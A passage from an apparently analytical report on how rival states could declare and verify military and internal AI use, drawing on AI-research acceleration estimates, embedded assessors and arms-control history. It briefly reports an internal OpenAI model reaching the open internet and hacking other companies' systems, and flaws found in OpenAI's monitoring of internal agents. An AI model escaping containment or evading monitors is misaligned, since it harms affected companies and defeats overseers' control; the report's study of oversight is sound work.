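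Amodei's answer shows that gaps in a developer's records limit what it can declare. Anthropic could truthfully declare that it supplied Claude to Palantir and still be unable to tell a rival whether Claude helped choose a particular target. Only the armed forces could disclose that, and only if they had kept adequate records.

The assurance about a human decision also leaves many questions unanswered. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds on average. Officers may have checked many targets before the war, and several officers can work at once, so the rate doesn't prove that anyone approved strikes carelessly. But a rival would want to know how long each officer had to review a target, what evidence the officer saw and how often officers rejected the system's suggestions.

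### Contract terms and Chinese procurement

Contracts can show what a military customer may do with a model, although their terms are often private. In July 2025 the Defense Department announced agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, but described the work only broadly. The public learned more when Anthropic refused to let its AI be used for surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Trump administration then ordered federal agencies to end their contracts with the company and stop using its software, Government Executive reported.

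A rival probably learned more from the dispute with Anthropic than from the announcements, because the dispute showed which limits the US government would not accept from a supplier. It is weak evidence that the government planned to cross those limits, since officials may only have wanted to set them themselves. OpenAI's published terms also restrict domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, but the limit on weapons applies only where law or policy requires human control. A rival comparing the two companies would have to study the exact wording, and it still wouldn't learn how the armed forces were using either model.

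The best public evidence of China's military use of AI comes from research papers, procurement notices and exhibitions. In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them from the army's Academy of Military Science, had adapted Meta's Llama model into ChatBIT, a tool for answering military questions. Meta's terms forbade military use, but because anyone could download the model, the company could do little beyond calling the use unauthorised. In 2025 Reuters reported that the state-owned arms maker Norinco had shown a military vehicle that used DeepSeek technology, and that Chinese military tenders mentioned DeepSeek's models.

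This is good evidence that the Chinese armed forces want commercial models, but much weaker evidence of how they use them. A research paper may describe an experiment that went no further, a tender shows what a buyer hopes to get, and an arms maker's exhibit is meant to win sales. An American analyst who counted all three as deployments would overestimate China's military use of AI. Official confirmation might take a long time, though, because a military that downloads a model doesn't even have to tell the developer.

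US contracts, and the arguments over them, reveal more about which uses of AI are permitted, while China's tenders reveal more about what it wants to buy. Neither country gives the other a reliable account of how it uses AI in operations.

### The case for the exemptions

A state can save lives on its own side by keeping its use of military AI secret. If Iran had known which kinds of imagery Maven relied on, it could have hidden its launchers from that kind of imaging or built decoys. Disclosing where AI is not used can also help an enemy. If a state declared that no AI system monitored a certain strait, a rival would know to send its submarines there.

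There are also practical reasons to keep defence out of general AI laws. A regulator that checks recruitment software may have no staff with security clearances, and any foreign intelligence service could read its public register. And if Washington published its military uses while Beijing did not, China would learn about American forces and the United States would get nothing in return.

These arguments justify protecting sensitive details better than they justify exempting a whole department. The Office of Management and Budget applies a narrower rule to civilian agencies. An agency may withhold a use where the law permits, but not to hide inefficiency or avoid embarrassment, and if only some details are sensitive, it must publish the rest. Under a similar rule, the navy could publish that it summarises stock reports with Model A and leave out the ships' names.

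An exemption also removes only the duty to disclose. A government that wanted to reassure a rival could still share information, in private if necessary, after declassifying it or clearing it for release. The exemptions therefore hinder declarations between states less than they seem to. The main obstacle is that a government has to want to make the declaration and decide how much of a secret use it can safely reveal.

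### Ways to disclose part of a secret use

A government can publish its rules for military AI without describing any operation. The United States issued a political declaration on responsible military use of AI in February 2023, and China answered that October with its own governance initiative. A rival can learn from such documents what officers are supposed to do and sometimes who must approve a system, but not whether the officers comply. Harack and colleagues observe that states apply their own interpretations of rules on AI weapons, and that other countries can see very little of how they do it. States also don't agree on when a drone counts as autonomous, and Shoker and colleagues suggest that the definition of autonomy could therefore be an early subject for confidence-building.

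A published policy, like a declaration, gives a rival a standard to cite if it finds evidence that the state broke its own rules.

A defence ministry could disclose its AI systems by category, publishing yearly totals of, for example, 140 for logistics, 30 for intelligence analysis and 3 for targeting. Some existing rules already require limited disclosure of this kind. If a US agency has waived required safeguards for AI uses that it withholds from its public inventory, it must still publish the number of such uses and how many safeguards it waived for each. From 2028, New York will publish anonymous, combined information about AI safety incidents, leaving out anything that would compromise national security.

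Totals would show a rival the broad direction of change, and a jump from 3 targeting systems to 20 would be worth asking about. But they wouldn't show how important each system is. Maven would count as one system, though it might matter more than all 140 in logistics. Totals also depend on how officials count. The civilian inventory grew by 105% in a year according to Government Executive and by nearly 70% according to FedScoop, evidently because they started from different totals for the year before. A rival would have good reason to doubt a secret list when two American publications differ this much over one they can both read.

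Harack and colleagues suggest that states could wait an agreed period before letting each other check how they had run a model, and could change that period as the agreement developed. A record of which ships lacked fuel pumps is dangerous to share the same day but much less so after two years. The navy could hand over a fingerprint of each day's log immediately and open the log itself later.

Opening the logs after a delay would give the rival no warning of a new use, and an agency that used the same sources for decades might never be able to open its records. Delayed disclosure is more useful for building a reputation. If the opened logs matched the declarations for several years, a rival would have some evidence that the navy tells the truth, at least about the systems it logs.

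A state can pledge that a person will make certain decisions, as the United States and China did in 2024 for the use of nuclear weapons. Of the options here, such a pledge addresses rivals' worst fears most directly and reveals the fewest secrets, but it is also among the hardest to check.

Harack and colleagues describe how a state might prove that a weapon's onboard AI cannot fire it. A neutral inspector would study the hardware to confirm this, and would somehow have to repeat the inspection for every weapon of that type. The inspection would probably reveal unrelated secrets. The state could also get round it by having an AI elsewhere send the signal to fire, although the weapon would then depend on a link that an enemy could jam. Another option is to show that the weapon has too little computing power, memory or electricity to operate on its own.

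These checks don't apply to a system like Maven, where the AI recommends and an officer decides. The hardware would be identical whether the officer reviewed each recommendation carefully or approved it automatically. A pledge would be more informative if it specified the review procedure, such as a minimum review time or a second officer's signature, though a rival would still have to take most of that on trust.

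The most ambitious idea, also from Harack and colleagues, is that an armed force could prove it was following an agreed rule without revealing anything else to the verifier, including where its computers were. They suggest research into data centres built in containers. Both states might inspect a container and fit it with monitoring equipment before the armed force moved it to a secret location. The equipment would produce fingerprints of the work inside, and a neutral data centre could later check the underlying records and report only whether they complied.

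In principle, this would remove much of the conflict between proof and secrecy. An intelligence agency could show that it used only an approved model, or that only certain users could ask about flaws in computer networks, without revealing any of the questions. But nobody has built such a system. It would need the neutral data centre, whose security problems are unsolved, and reporting equipment that doesn't reveal the container's location.

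The result would also be only as reassuring as the rule being checked. A rule such as "no nuclear targeting" would work only if the software could reliably recognise nuclear targeting, and an analyst might ask about a missile base for many reasons. Even if a rival accepted a "yes" for every inspected container, it could still worry about chips that the armed force had never declared. Harack and colleagues state that their methods for checking how states run models prove nothing about hardware outside the agreement.

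## Internal use of models to speed up AI research

Some of the chips that would worry a rival most may be in Company B's own data centre, where its engineers use an unreleased version of Model A to write code, run experiments and help design the next version. The navy's declaration would not cover this work, because the navy is not the user.

Internal use leaves fewer traces than a service sold to customers, who sign contracts, pay bills and complain when the service stops. A rival can't buy access to the model to test it, and may not know that it exists. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, points out that companies use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before any release. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview, a model with advanced cyberattack skills, for at least six weeks before the company announced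 it.

Use and capability also can't be fully separated when a company uses a model for AI research. After a year of this work, the company may have a far stronger model, whereas a hospital that used the original model for a year would still have the same one. Declaring this use therefore means partly forecasting capability, the subject a state hoped to avoid by disclosing use.

How quickly capability would grow depends on a feedback loop, which Davidson (2026) divides into three steps in *Updates from METR report*: better models do more research work, the extra work adds to total research effort, and the extra effort produces better models. If every step is strong enough, progress keeps accelerating even without more chips. Davidson thinks a shortage of computing power could weaken the second step, because researchers need chips to test their ideas.

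Even a steady increase in speed would matter to a rival. Suppose one state is a year ahead of another and both progress at the same rate. If the leader then doubles its pace and the follower doesn't, after twelve months the follower will need two years at its own pace to get to the point the leader has reached.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

Companies and outside analysts disagree about whether progress has become faster, and about how much of any increase is due to AI.

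Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) reported no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and said that humans remained involved in the parts AI was starting to take over. Decrypt reported that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but that a person still needed to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Google attributed the model's unusually high score to more computing power and investment in the organisation.

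The lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different impression in an interview with the Financial Times on 29 November, after Google had released four Gemini 4 models in about five weeks. According to *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026), he called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in both their quality and the pace of release, but did not claim that the process ran without people.

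Both accounts could be true, because AI may have sped up several steps while a slower one limited overall progress, and because the interview came after three more releases. But a rival can't get a usable number from either. The 88% figure measures whether people were involved, not how long the work took. An engineer who spends a minute approving a change may count the same as one who spends a day on it, so research could become much faster while the percentage stayed the same.

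OpenAI's record of pretraining loss shows a clearer change, with Cotra and Denain calculating a roughly sevenfold acceleration since early 2026. Standard scaling laws, which relate a model's loss to the resources used in training, would suggest a slowdown instead. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) thinks AI could conceivably produce a flood of improvements in this first stage of training as early as 2027.

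The record shows that the models improved, but not why. gw (2026), an anonymous contributor to the online forum LessWrong, offers a more ordinary explanation in *gw's Shortform*. On this account, OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up the first stage of training. Once it solved the problem, it could apply two years of human research at once, with plenty of chips ready. Mowshowitz observes that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, which fits this explanation.

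There are doubts about the measurement too. Mowshowitz reports that Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI used only a small amount of text for the test. Two broader indices of capability also show no such break. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, METR suggested on 5 December that models may differ in how well they use additional output, such as the text they write while working through a problem. This hypothesis might explain the mismatch.

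The most detailed estimate concerns Anthropic, where METR's assessors interviewed staff and studied internal data for eleven weeks. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, although 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. On Anthropic's combined index of test results, improvement was 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and adding other developers' models gave 1.4.

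METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, reviewed the wider evidence in August 2026. Anthropic's own tests suggested that its Mythos models had set a faster trend, but independent tests by Epoch AI showed no recent acceleration. The evidence that models can do research is stronger. In one experiment, Anthropic's models and two human researchers each had about five to seven days to work on an open problem in AI safety. The models improved performance by 97% and the humans by 23%. But good results on one problem don't show how much faster a whole company works, because staff still have to choose the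 problems and find chips for the experiments.

A foreign government is unlikely to get as much access as METR had, and even METR could not produce a precise estimate. If two states agreed that neither would more than double its historical rate of progress, METR's estimate of 1.9 times the historical rate would put Anthropic just under the limit, but the confidence interval would extend well above it, so the states could argue about compliance for months even if both were honest.

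### What a company could disclose

A company could disclose the activities behind its progress as well as the overall pace. IFP recommends that frontier companies voluntarily publish five kinds of information:

- General capability and the science of AI, including how well internal systems handle long or messy tasks, and how much data, algorithms and computing power each contribute to progress.
- Skill at AI research, measured by tests of writing code, designing chips, generating ideas, running experiments and managing projects.
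- The company's own automation of research, including which tasks it delegates to AI and how often people review the work.
- Risk management, including safety plans, what the company does to carry them out, and incidents.
- Specifications of model behaviour, which are the documents that describe the values and rules a company trains its models to follow.

Disclosing how a company automates its own research is closest to a declaration of use. IFP would include the share of experiments that AI designed, changes in the number of human researchers, the gap in test results between internal and released models, and how the company divides its computing power among training, other research and customers.

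IFP wrote its list mainly for American policymakers and the public. The table below gives an assessment of what a rival state could do with some of these figures.

| Figure | Could a rival check it? | What it might give away |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power for research and for customers | Roughly, from chips, electricity and sales | How much the company could still move to research |
| Tasks delegated to AI | Only with internal records | Research methods and bottlenecks |
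| Frequency of human review | Only with internal records, which may not show how careful the review was | Where a spy or hacker could act unnoticed |
| Gap between internal and released models | Only after the company releases the internal model | The size of the company's lead |
| Number of human researchers | Roughly, from job advertisements and professional profiles | Little |
| A better training method | Yes, by repeating the experiment | The method itself |

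A rough check can miss a lot of cheating. Suppose Company B declares that it uses 400,000 of its million chips for customers and 600,000 for research. Its rival estimates from outside that the company has between 900,000 and 1.1 million chips, and that customers use between 300,000 and 500,000. The research total could then be anywhere from 400,000 to 800,000, which is consistent with the declaration but would allow Company B to have up to a third more research chips than it declared.

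The gap between internal and released models is easier to check after a delay. Company B could privately give its rival an internal model's score on an agreed test in August and release the model in October. The rival could then run the test itself to check the August score. Company B might change the model before release, though, and the method doesn't work for models the company never releases.

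IFP considers the commercial and geopolitical risks of publication manageable. It expects most frontier companies in the United States and China already understand the general technical measures, so publishing them probably wouldn't change the balance between the two countries. It makes an exception for new breakthroughs that foreign companies don't know about. It also thinks the public interest in how companies automate research outweighs their commercial concerns, but would not legally require them to publish this information.

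Anthropic's redactions of METR's assessment suggest that companies see more risk in disclosure. The material METR saw but could not describe publicly included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

### Research that runs on inference

A declaration that treated training as development and inference as ordinary service, and monitored only the training, would be simpler but would miss much of the automated research. A model doing research uses inference to propose a hypothesis, write the code to test it and interpret the results. IFP lists designing experiments and generating synthetic data (training material written by AI) among the research activities that are not training.

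For example, Company B could have 10,000 copies of Model A look for ways to make training more efficient. Power and network measurements could at best confirm that the chips were running inference, which they would also do when serving customers. The copies might exchange only text and code, and this traffic would stay far below a bandwidth limit designed to prevent large training runs.

Some experiments would still require training, so limiting training would slow the research. But researchers can test many ideas on small models, within a single group of chips. Company B could also save its ideas during a pause and use them all when the pause ended. If gw's explanation of OpenAI's progress is right, something similar has already happened by accident, when two years of research produced results at the same time. The saved ideas would be less useful if many failed on larger models. Davidson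 notes that some progress may depend on algorithms that only emerge at a larger scale, in which case a limit on training would slow the research more.

A declaration would therefore have to separate inference for customers from inference for the developer's own research. The best evidence is the company's record of who sent each request, but the company controls that record. It could send its research requests through a subsidiary that appears in the record as a customer. An outside customer might also be using the model to develop AI, so even a genuine sale doesn't rule out AI research.

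### What the law requires, and who receives it

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI all cover internal use. According to Maheshwari and colleagues, each calls for plans to manage the risks and for reports on the safeguards and remaining dangers. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress, would add federal duties, which the table lists as IFP described them in August. Transformer reported in December that the bill's sponsor, Representative Lori Trahan, had revised it and that it was not yet law.

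| Rule | Main duties on internal use | Who receives the information |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | A published safety framework; regular summaries of catastrophic risk assessments | The public gets the framework; California's Office of Emergency Services gets the summaries in confidence |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Similar to SB 53 | The public, and an office in New York's Department of Financial Services |
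| EU code of practice, for companies that sign it | Plans for managing risk; reports on safeguards and remaining risks | Mainly the European Commission's AI Office |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | A published account of how the company reviews risk before internal use; periodic risk summaries; notice of critical incidents within 72 hours | The public gets the account; the Department of Commerce gets the summaries in confidence |

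A foreign government could read the published frameworks but not the confidential summaries, so it would learn how a company plans to control a dangerous model without learning how many copies were doing research in a given week. Maheshwari and colleagues also recommend that companies report signs of insider threats mainly to regulators, in confidence. This is sensible, since a public account of how an employee might misuse a model could help someone do it.

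IFP points out that neither state law requires any disclosure specific to automated research. In its view, neither would have required OpenAI to disclose that a model in internal use had reached the open internet and hacked into other companies' systems. Another federal bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act of June 2026, comes closer to addressing a rival's concern. It would require a report if an internal model showed, without prompting, that it could materially accelerate AI research.

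These rules are mostly about accidents and misuse. A rival state may worry more about internal use that succeeds, because a company could comply with every rule in the table, run its research safely and still give its country a military advantage.

The US government may know more about AI companies than these laws require them to disclose. In August 2026 leading AI companies agreed to a voluntary framework that lets the government review frontier models, according to Fortune (2026). The administration does not plan to publish the framework, so outsiders can't see which models it covers or what the thresholds are, and the Chinese government has nothing it can check.

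### Assessors inside the companies

A company could let independent assessors see its secrets and have them publish only their conclusions. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff would have access similar to employees'. It compared them to the examiners regulators station inside banks. In November, *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described OpenAI's agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

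METR has shown some independence from Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) judged that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and criticised a staff survey partly for its small sample and imprecise questions. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

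An assessor can also show how much the wording of a disclosure matters. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was making its research much faster, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought more likely to be too high than too low, though it also considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Although the public statement wasn't false, a rival could easily have taken it to mean a speedup well below two.

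Even without the redactions, the assessment would have been less complete than a rival would want. Bot Mutiny reports that, midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety research and work on new capabilities. METR had not yet reached a conclusion, so one of the figures most useful to a foreign government remained unverified.

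METR took no payment for the assessment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. METR disclosed this, and a colleague who had no such conflict reviewed that person's work. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. These are reasons for some caution, but METR deserves credit for publishing them.

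Assessors can find weaknesses that a company has missed. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent three weeks examining how OpenAI monitors its internal agents and found vulnerabilities, according to Bot Mutiny. OpenAI reported that it had repaired those affecting live systems, but METR has not verified the repairs. Such an assessment is better evidence than a company's assurance, though it describes a system at only one point in time.

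The Chinese government would have further reasons for doubt. METR is an American organisation, and its staff see what an American company chooses to show them. The US government could press either to keep quiet about a military project. METR also has no duty to report to China, and if Anthropic removed a sentence from a published assessment, China would have no right to see it. Even an honest assessment of Anthropic would not cover a government laboratory that had never invited METR.

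Sending a Chinese assessor would solve some of these problems, but Anthropic would have to treat the assessor as a possible spy. An American assessor in a Chinese company would face the same suspicion. IFP recommends that US intelligence agencies collect more information on the executives, leading researchers and computer systems of Chinese AI laboratories. A Chinese official who read that could reasonably suspect an American assessor of working for those agencies.

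Each country could instead use its own assessors and agree with the other on questions and methods. The results would at least be comparable, and either country could ask about a sudden change in the other's. Neither would have to admit the other's staff, but each would still have to trust the other's assessors.

### The July letter and talks between states

In a July 2026 letter, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Their request is based on the claims that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that this would be dangerous, and that having the option to control the pace is a good response.

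IFP finds empirical support for the first claim, but the timing is very uncertain. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic have estimated that full automation will arrive by 2028, while a simple METR forecast is that AI will do more than 99% of the tasks by 2032. The other two claims depend more on argument. IFP worries that dangerous capabilities could arrive before defences are ready, that companies could lose control of their models, and that a company with much stronger internal models than anyone else could gain too much power.

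The letter does not specify what pacing would involve. IFP suggests that governments first identify the automated research most likely to cause severe harm and set thresholds for it. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move people and computing power to serving customers, developing new applications or making AI safer. Progress could still be much faster than it is today. Such an agreement between states would need disclosure of internal use, because each side would want to know whether the other had moved its resources.

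The best argument for including internal research in talks is that such research could make every other declaration obsolete. A rival may accept that the navy uses version 4 of Model A only for spare parts, but a much stronger version 5 could change what the navy can do. Fast progress would also leave less time to negotiate, so the two governments would need to agree on terms and test their verification methods beforehand. IFP therefore recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to develop joint guidelines for rapid capability growth and prepare ways to verify them.

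Talks could also help the weaker state more than the stronger one. If the United States disclosed which research tasks it had automated, China might learn which approaches worked and copy them. If the figures showed a large American lead, China might spend more on catching up or on stealing the models. If they showed a small one, Washington might decide that slowing down was too risky. An agreement that is hard to verify would also favour whichever side was more willing to cheat, whereas IFP wants policies that don't put cautious countries at a disadvantage.

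Slowing research could delay medical treatments and other benefits, even if both sides comply. China may also doubt American motives. The same IFP report that recommends joint guidelines also recommends tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment to extend the American lead. IFP argues that a longer lead would give the United States more time to manage the risks, but a Chinese negotiator may see the controls as an attempt to make a temporary advantage permanent.

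On 29 September President Trump published an AI safety accord signed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, according to *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that its voluntary commitments cover internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. But Trump rejected calls to cooperate with China, despite progress at his summit with Xi Jinping that month, according to *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (The Star, 2026).

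A pledge that a person must approve every frontier training run might be an easier first step than disclosing figures on research. Kavukcuoglu says that Google will keep human oversight of the process, and Kaplan writes that developers must avoid recursive self-improvement without it, so the pledge might require little change from their companies. It would reveal almost nothing about methods or computing power, but it would also do little to slow the pace of research, because a person could approve a run in a minute after AI had done months of research to prepare it.

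## What earlier agreements based on declared use achieved

A pledge to keep a person in charge of AI research is a promise about how a state will use a technology, and governments have made such promises since the 1950s. Nuclear, chemical and biological agreements all let countries keep a dangerous technology for peaceful work but forbid them to make weapons with it. Governments have cheated on all three, and the agreements differ greatly in how closely anyone checks compliance.

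### A reactor for peaceful purposes

In April 1956 Canada agreed to give India a research reactor, CIRUS. According to NonPro Archive's *CIRUS Reactor* (1956), the agreement limited the reactor to peaceful purposes. The United States supplied its heavy water on a similar condition. Dawn notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had no inspection system when Canada made the sale. The Canadian agreement contained what the National Security Archive calls minimal safeguards, so in practice Canada was relying on India's word.

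A reactor like CIRUS makes plutonium whatever its owner intends. How long the fuel stays inside is one clue to the purpose, because operators get the plutonium best suited to bombs by removing the fuel early. In 1968 Canadian inspectors saw data suggesting that India was removing fuel early. Firstpost's *US was wary of India's nuclear programme even in 1960s* reports that they thought India could make up to 12 kg of plutonium a year. The IAEA now assumes that a first bomb would need less than that.

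Canadian experts disagreed about what such signs meant. In 1972 the chairman of Canada's Atomic Energy Control Board returned from India convinced that there was "no chance" of a test under its current leaders, and that preparing one would take three or four years, according to *US Embassy Canada cable 391 to State Department, 'India's Nuclear Intentions'* (1972), in the Wilson Center Digital Archive. Other officials on the board thought a year would be enough, and pointed out that information on India's plutonium production had stopped coming about 18 months earlier. The Canadian government believed that India could not prepare a test without giving some sign of it, according to *State Department cable 50634 to US Embassy Canada, 'Indian Nuclear Intentions'*, in the same archive.

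India exploded a nuclear device on 18 May 1974, using plutonium from the CIRUS reactor. According to the National Security Archive's *U.S. Post-Mortem on 1974 Indian Test Criticized Intelligence Community Performance* (2011), the test surprised the United States partly because its intelligence agencies had not been looking for signs of one.

India called the test a peaceful nuclear explosion. It now admits that it was testing a weapon design, according to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2006), which describes the test as cheating. But the two sides had never agreed on what "peaceful" meant. In the 1960s and 1970s, some engineers hoped to use nuclear explosions for mining and digging canals, and India had insisted on its freedom to do so. The United States told India in 1970 that it would not count any explosion as a peaceful use, but India rejected that interpretation. On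 the day of the test, an American diplomat reviewed Indian officials' public statements about their plans and found "no dissimulation" in them (Schneider 1974, *Indian Nuclear Explosion*).

After India's nuclear test, Canada suspended nuclear cooperation with India, and its foreign minister declared that trust between the two countries "was gone". The Statesman reports this, along with the opposing view that India had violated no agreement. The legal scholar Mazer argued that the test showed moral pressure and promises of peaceful use to be an inadequate basis for stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. Exporters began to demand stricter safeguards, and an American initiative in 1974 led to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, in which exporters coordinate their rules.

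Canada did not conclude another nuclear cooperation agreement with India until 2010. By then India had agreed to separate its civilian sites from its military ones and open the civilian sites to the IAEA, according to the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission. The new arrangement is easier to check than the 1956 promise, because an inspector can confirm that material stays at a civilian site without judging what its owner intends.

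### Iraq and the search for undeclared work

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which India did not join, had already removed the ambiguity about explosions for its members. Apart from the five states that the treaty recognises as nuclear powers, members may not build nuclear weapons "or other nuclear explosive devices". They may still enrich uranium and separate plutonium if they declare the material and let the IAEA check it. Vaynman and Volpe quote an American official who said in 1967 that intelligence agencies could often find a nuclear plant by themselves, but that what went on inside was "usually impossible to determine without inspection".

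Iraq joined the treaty and declared the fuel for its research reactors. IAEA inspectors visited regularly and found the declared fuel where it should have been. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with much wider powers discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Some of the work was done at Tuwaitha, the main declared site, in buildings that the earlier inspectors hadn't visited because Iraq had declared no nuclear material there. Iraq had also started a crash project in 1990 to turn its declared reactor fuel into a bomb, and hoped to finish before anyone could stop it.

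Iraq's figures for its declared fuel had been accurate but had not covered the rest of its nuclear programme. The IAEA's main response was the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that its board approved in 1997 and states can add to their existing obligations. A state that adopts it must also declare activities that involve no nuclear material, such as making centrifuge parts or researching enrichment, and describe every building on its nuclear sites. Inspectors can ask to enter many of these places at 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already on the site. They can also wipe surfaces to collect dust, which may contain traces of undeclared uranium.

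The agency could now look for signs of undeclared work as well as count declared material. About 140 countries have adopted the protocol, but it is voluntary, and Iran stopped applying it in 2021.

Like the inspectors in Iraq before 1991, a verifier who checked only Company B's logs could miss activity that the state had not declared. An AI version of the protocol would have to require the state to declare related activity, such as chip purchases, spare data centres and military software designed to work with Model A, and allow verifiers to visit places that the state had not listed.

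### Chemicals that are weapons only if someone intends it

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, comes closest to a rule about use. It treats any toxic chemical as a weapon unless the owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or protection against chemical attack, and holds types and quantities that fit that purpose. A waterworks can therefore legally keep a tank of chlorine, but the same tank is a chemical weapon if an army plans to drop it on a town. In 2020 the convention's members told Syria to declare any chlorine it did not intend for a permitted purpose.

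A test of purpose covers even chemicals that nobody has invented yet. But inspectors can't see an intention, so the convention also lists particular chemicals in three groups. A country may hold no more than one tonne in total of the most dangerous group, and must declare plants that handle the others above set amounts. In a normal year, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects about 240 of the roughly 5,000 industrial sites open to inspection. At that rate it would inspect the average site about once in 20 years, but it visits riskier sites more often. Vaynman and Volpe note that chemical companies pressed for limits on inspections to protect their trade secrets.

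Any member can also demand a challenge inspection, a search at short notice anywhere in another member's territory. No member has ever demanded one.

By July 2023 the OPCW had verified the destruction of every stockpile that its members had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents. That is a considerable achievement, but it covers only what members declared, and Syria's declaration was incomplete.

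Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013 under Western pressure, weeks after a sarin attack on Ghouta, near Damascus. It declared 26 locations connected with chemical weapons. Inspectors confirmed that Syria had destroyed all 27 declared production facilities, and other countries destroyed the chemicals it shipped out in 2014. But that year inspectors also began to find gaps and contradictions in the declaration. They eventually raised 26 issues, of which only seven had been resolved by May 2026, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026).

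Arms Control Today's *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (2026) recounts that Syria attacked the town of Khan Shaykhun with sarin in 2017 and that a chlorine attack followed in Douma in 2018. In 2020 the OPCW's Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to correct its declaration, but Syria did nothing. The OPCW's member states took away its voting rights the following year.

Inspectors found the hidden weapons only after rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. The new government opened sites and handed over more than 60,000 pages of documents, and the inspectors interviewed people who had worked on the programme. In May 2026 the searchers found more than 70 rockets and bombs and ingredients for sarin, according to The National's *Syria finds remnants of Assad's chemical weapons* (2026). Some of the rockets were the same type as those that hit Ghouta. The OPCW has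 information that more than 100 other locations may have been involved in the programme.

Members restored Syria's voting rights in July (Taha, 2026, *Syria regains voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog*). In August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 bombs, the first such work in Syria in a decade, according to *Syria begins destroying Assad-era chemical weapons* (Reuters, 2026). Syria announced the destruction of a first chemical missile on 26 November, and *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques* (Shatta, 2026) gives the official account.

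The inspectors therefore suspected within about a year that the declaration was false, but they could not find the weapons until the government changed. Their suspicion let other governments know not to rely on Syria's word, but it did not protect the people of Khan Shaykhun. Even the discovery in May did not persuade Russia, Assad's former ally, which told the Security Council that the OPCW had "long ago compromised itself", according to UN Geneva's *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria, including type used in notorious Ghouta* (2026).

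### Biology without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, also has a purpose test. Members may not make or keep germs and toxins of types or in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". A laboratory can grow anthrax to test a vaccine, but it would struggle to justify growing a tonne. The convention does not provide for routine inspections. A member that suspects another of a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block an investigation.

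Members of the Biological Weapons Convention have exchanged information every year since 1987 in place of inspections. They report on high-security laboratories, biological defence programmes, vaccine factories, unusual disease outbreaks and any past weapons work. At an August 2025 meeting, the United Nations restated the aim of these exchanges as preventing or reducing "ambiguities, doubts and suspicions".

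CBW Events (2025), which publishes reports on the convention's meetings, counted 106 returns in 2023, 113 in 2024 and 101 by August 2025. Participation has risen for most of the past decade, but about 40% of the convention's nearly 190 members sent nothing in 2024. Governments can keep their returns from the public. Shearer, Potter and colleagues, in *BWC confidence-building measures*, call the exchange promising but find that it has been limited because too few states take part, states doubt whether others' returns are accurate and complete, hardly anyone analyses the returns, and many are hard to get hold of.

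The Soviet Union helped sponsor the convention and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Part of it operated inside Biopreparat, an organisation that officially made medicines and vaccines. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. When the information exchange began in 1987, the Soviet Union took part without mentioning its weapons programme.

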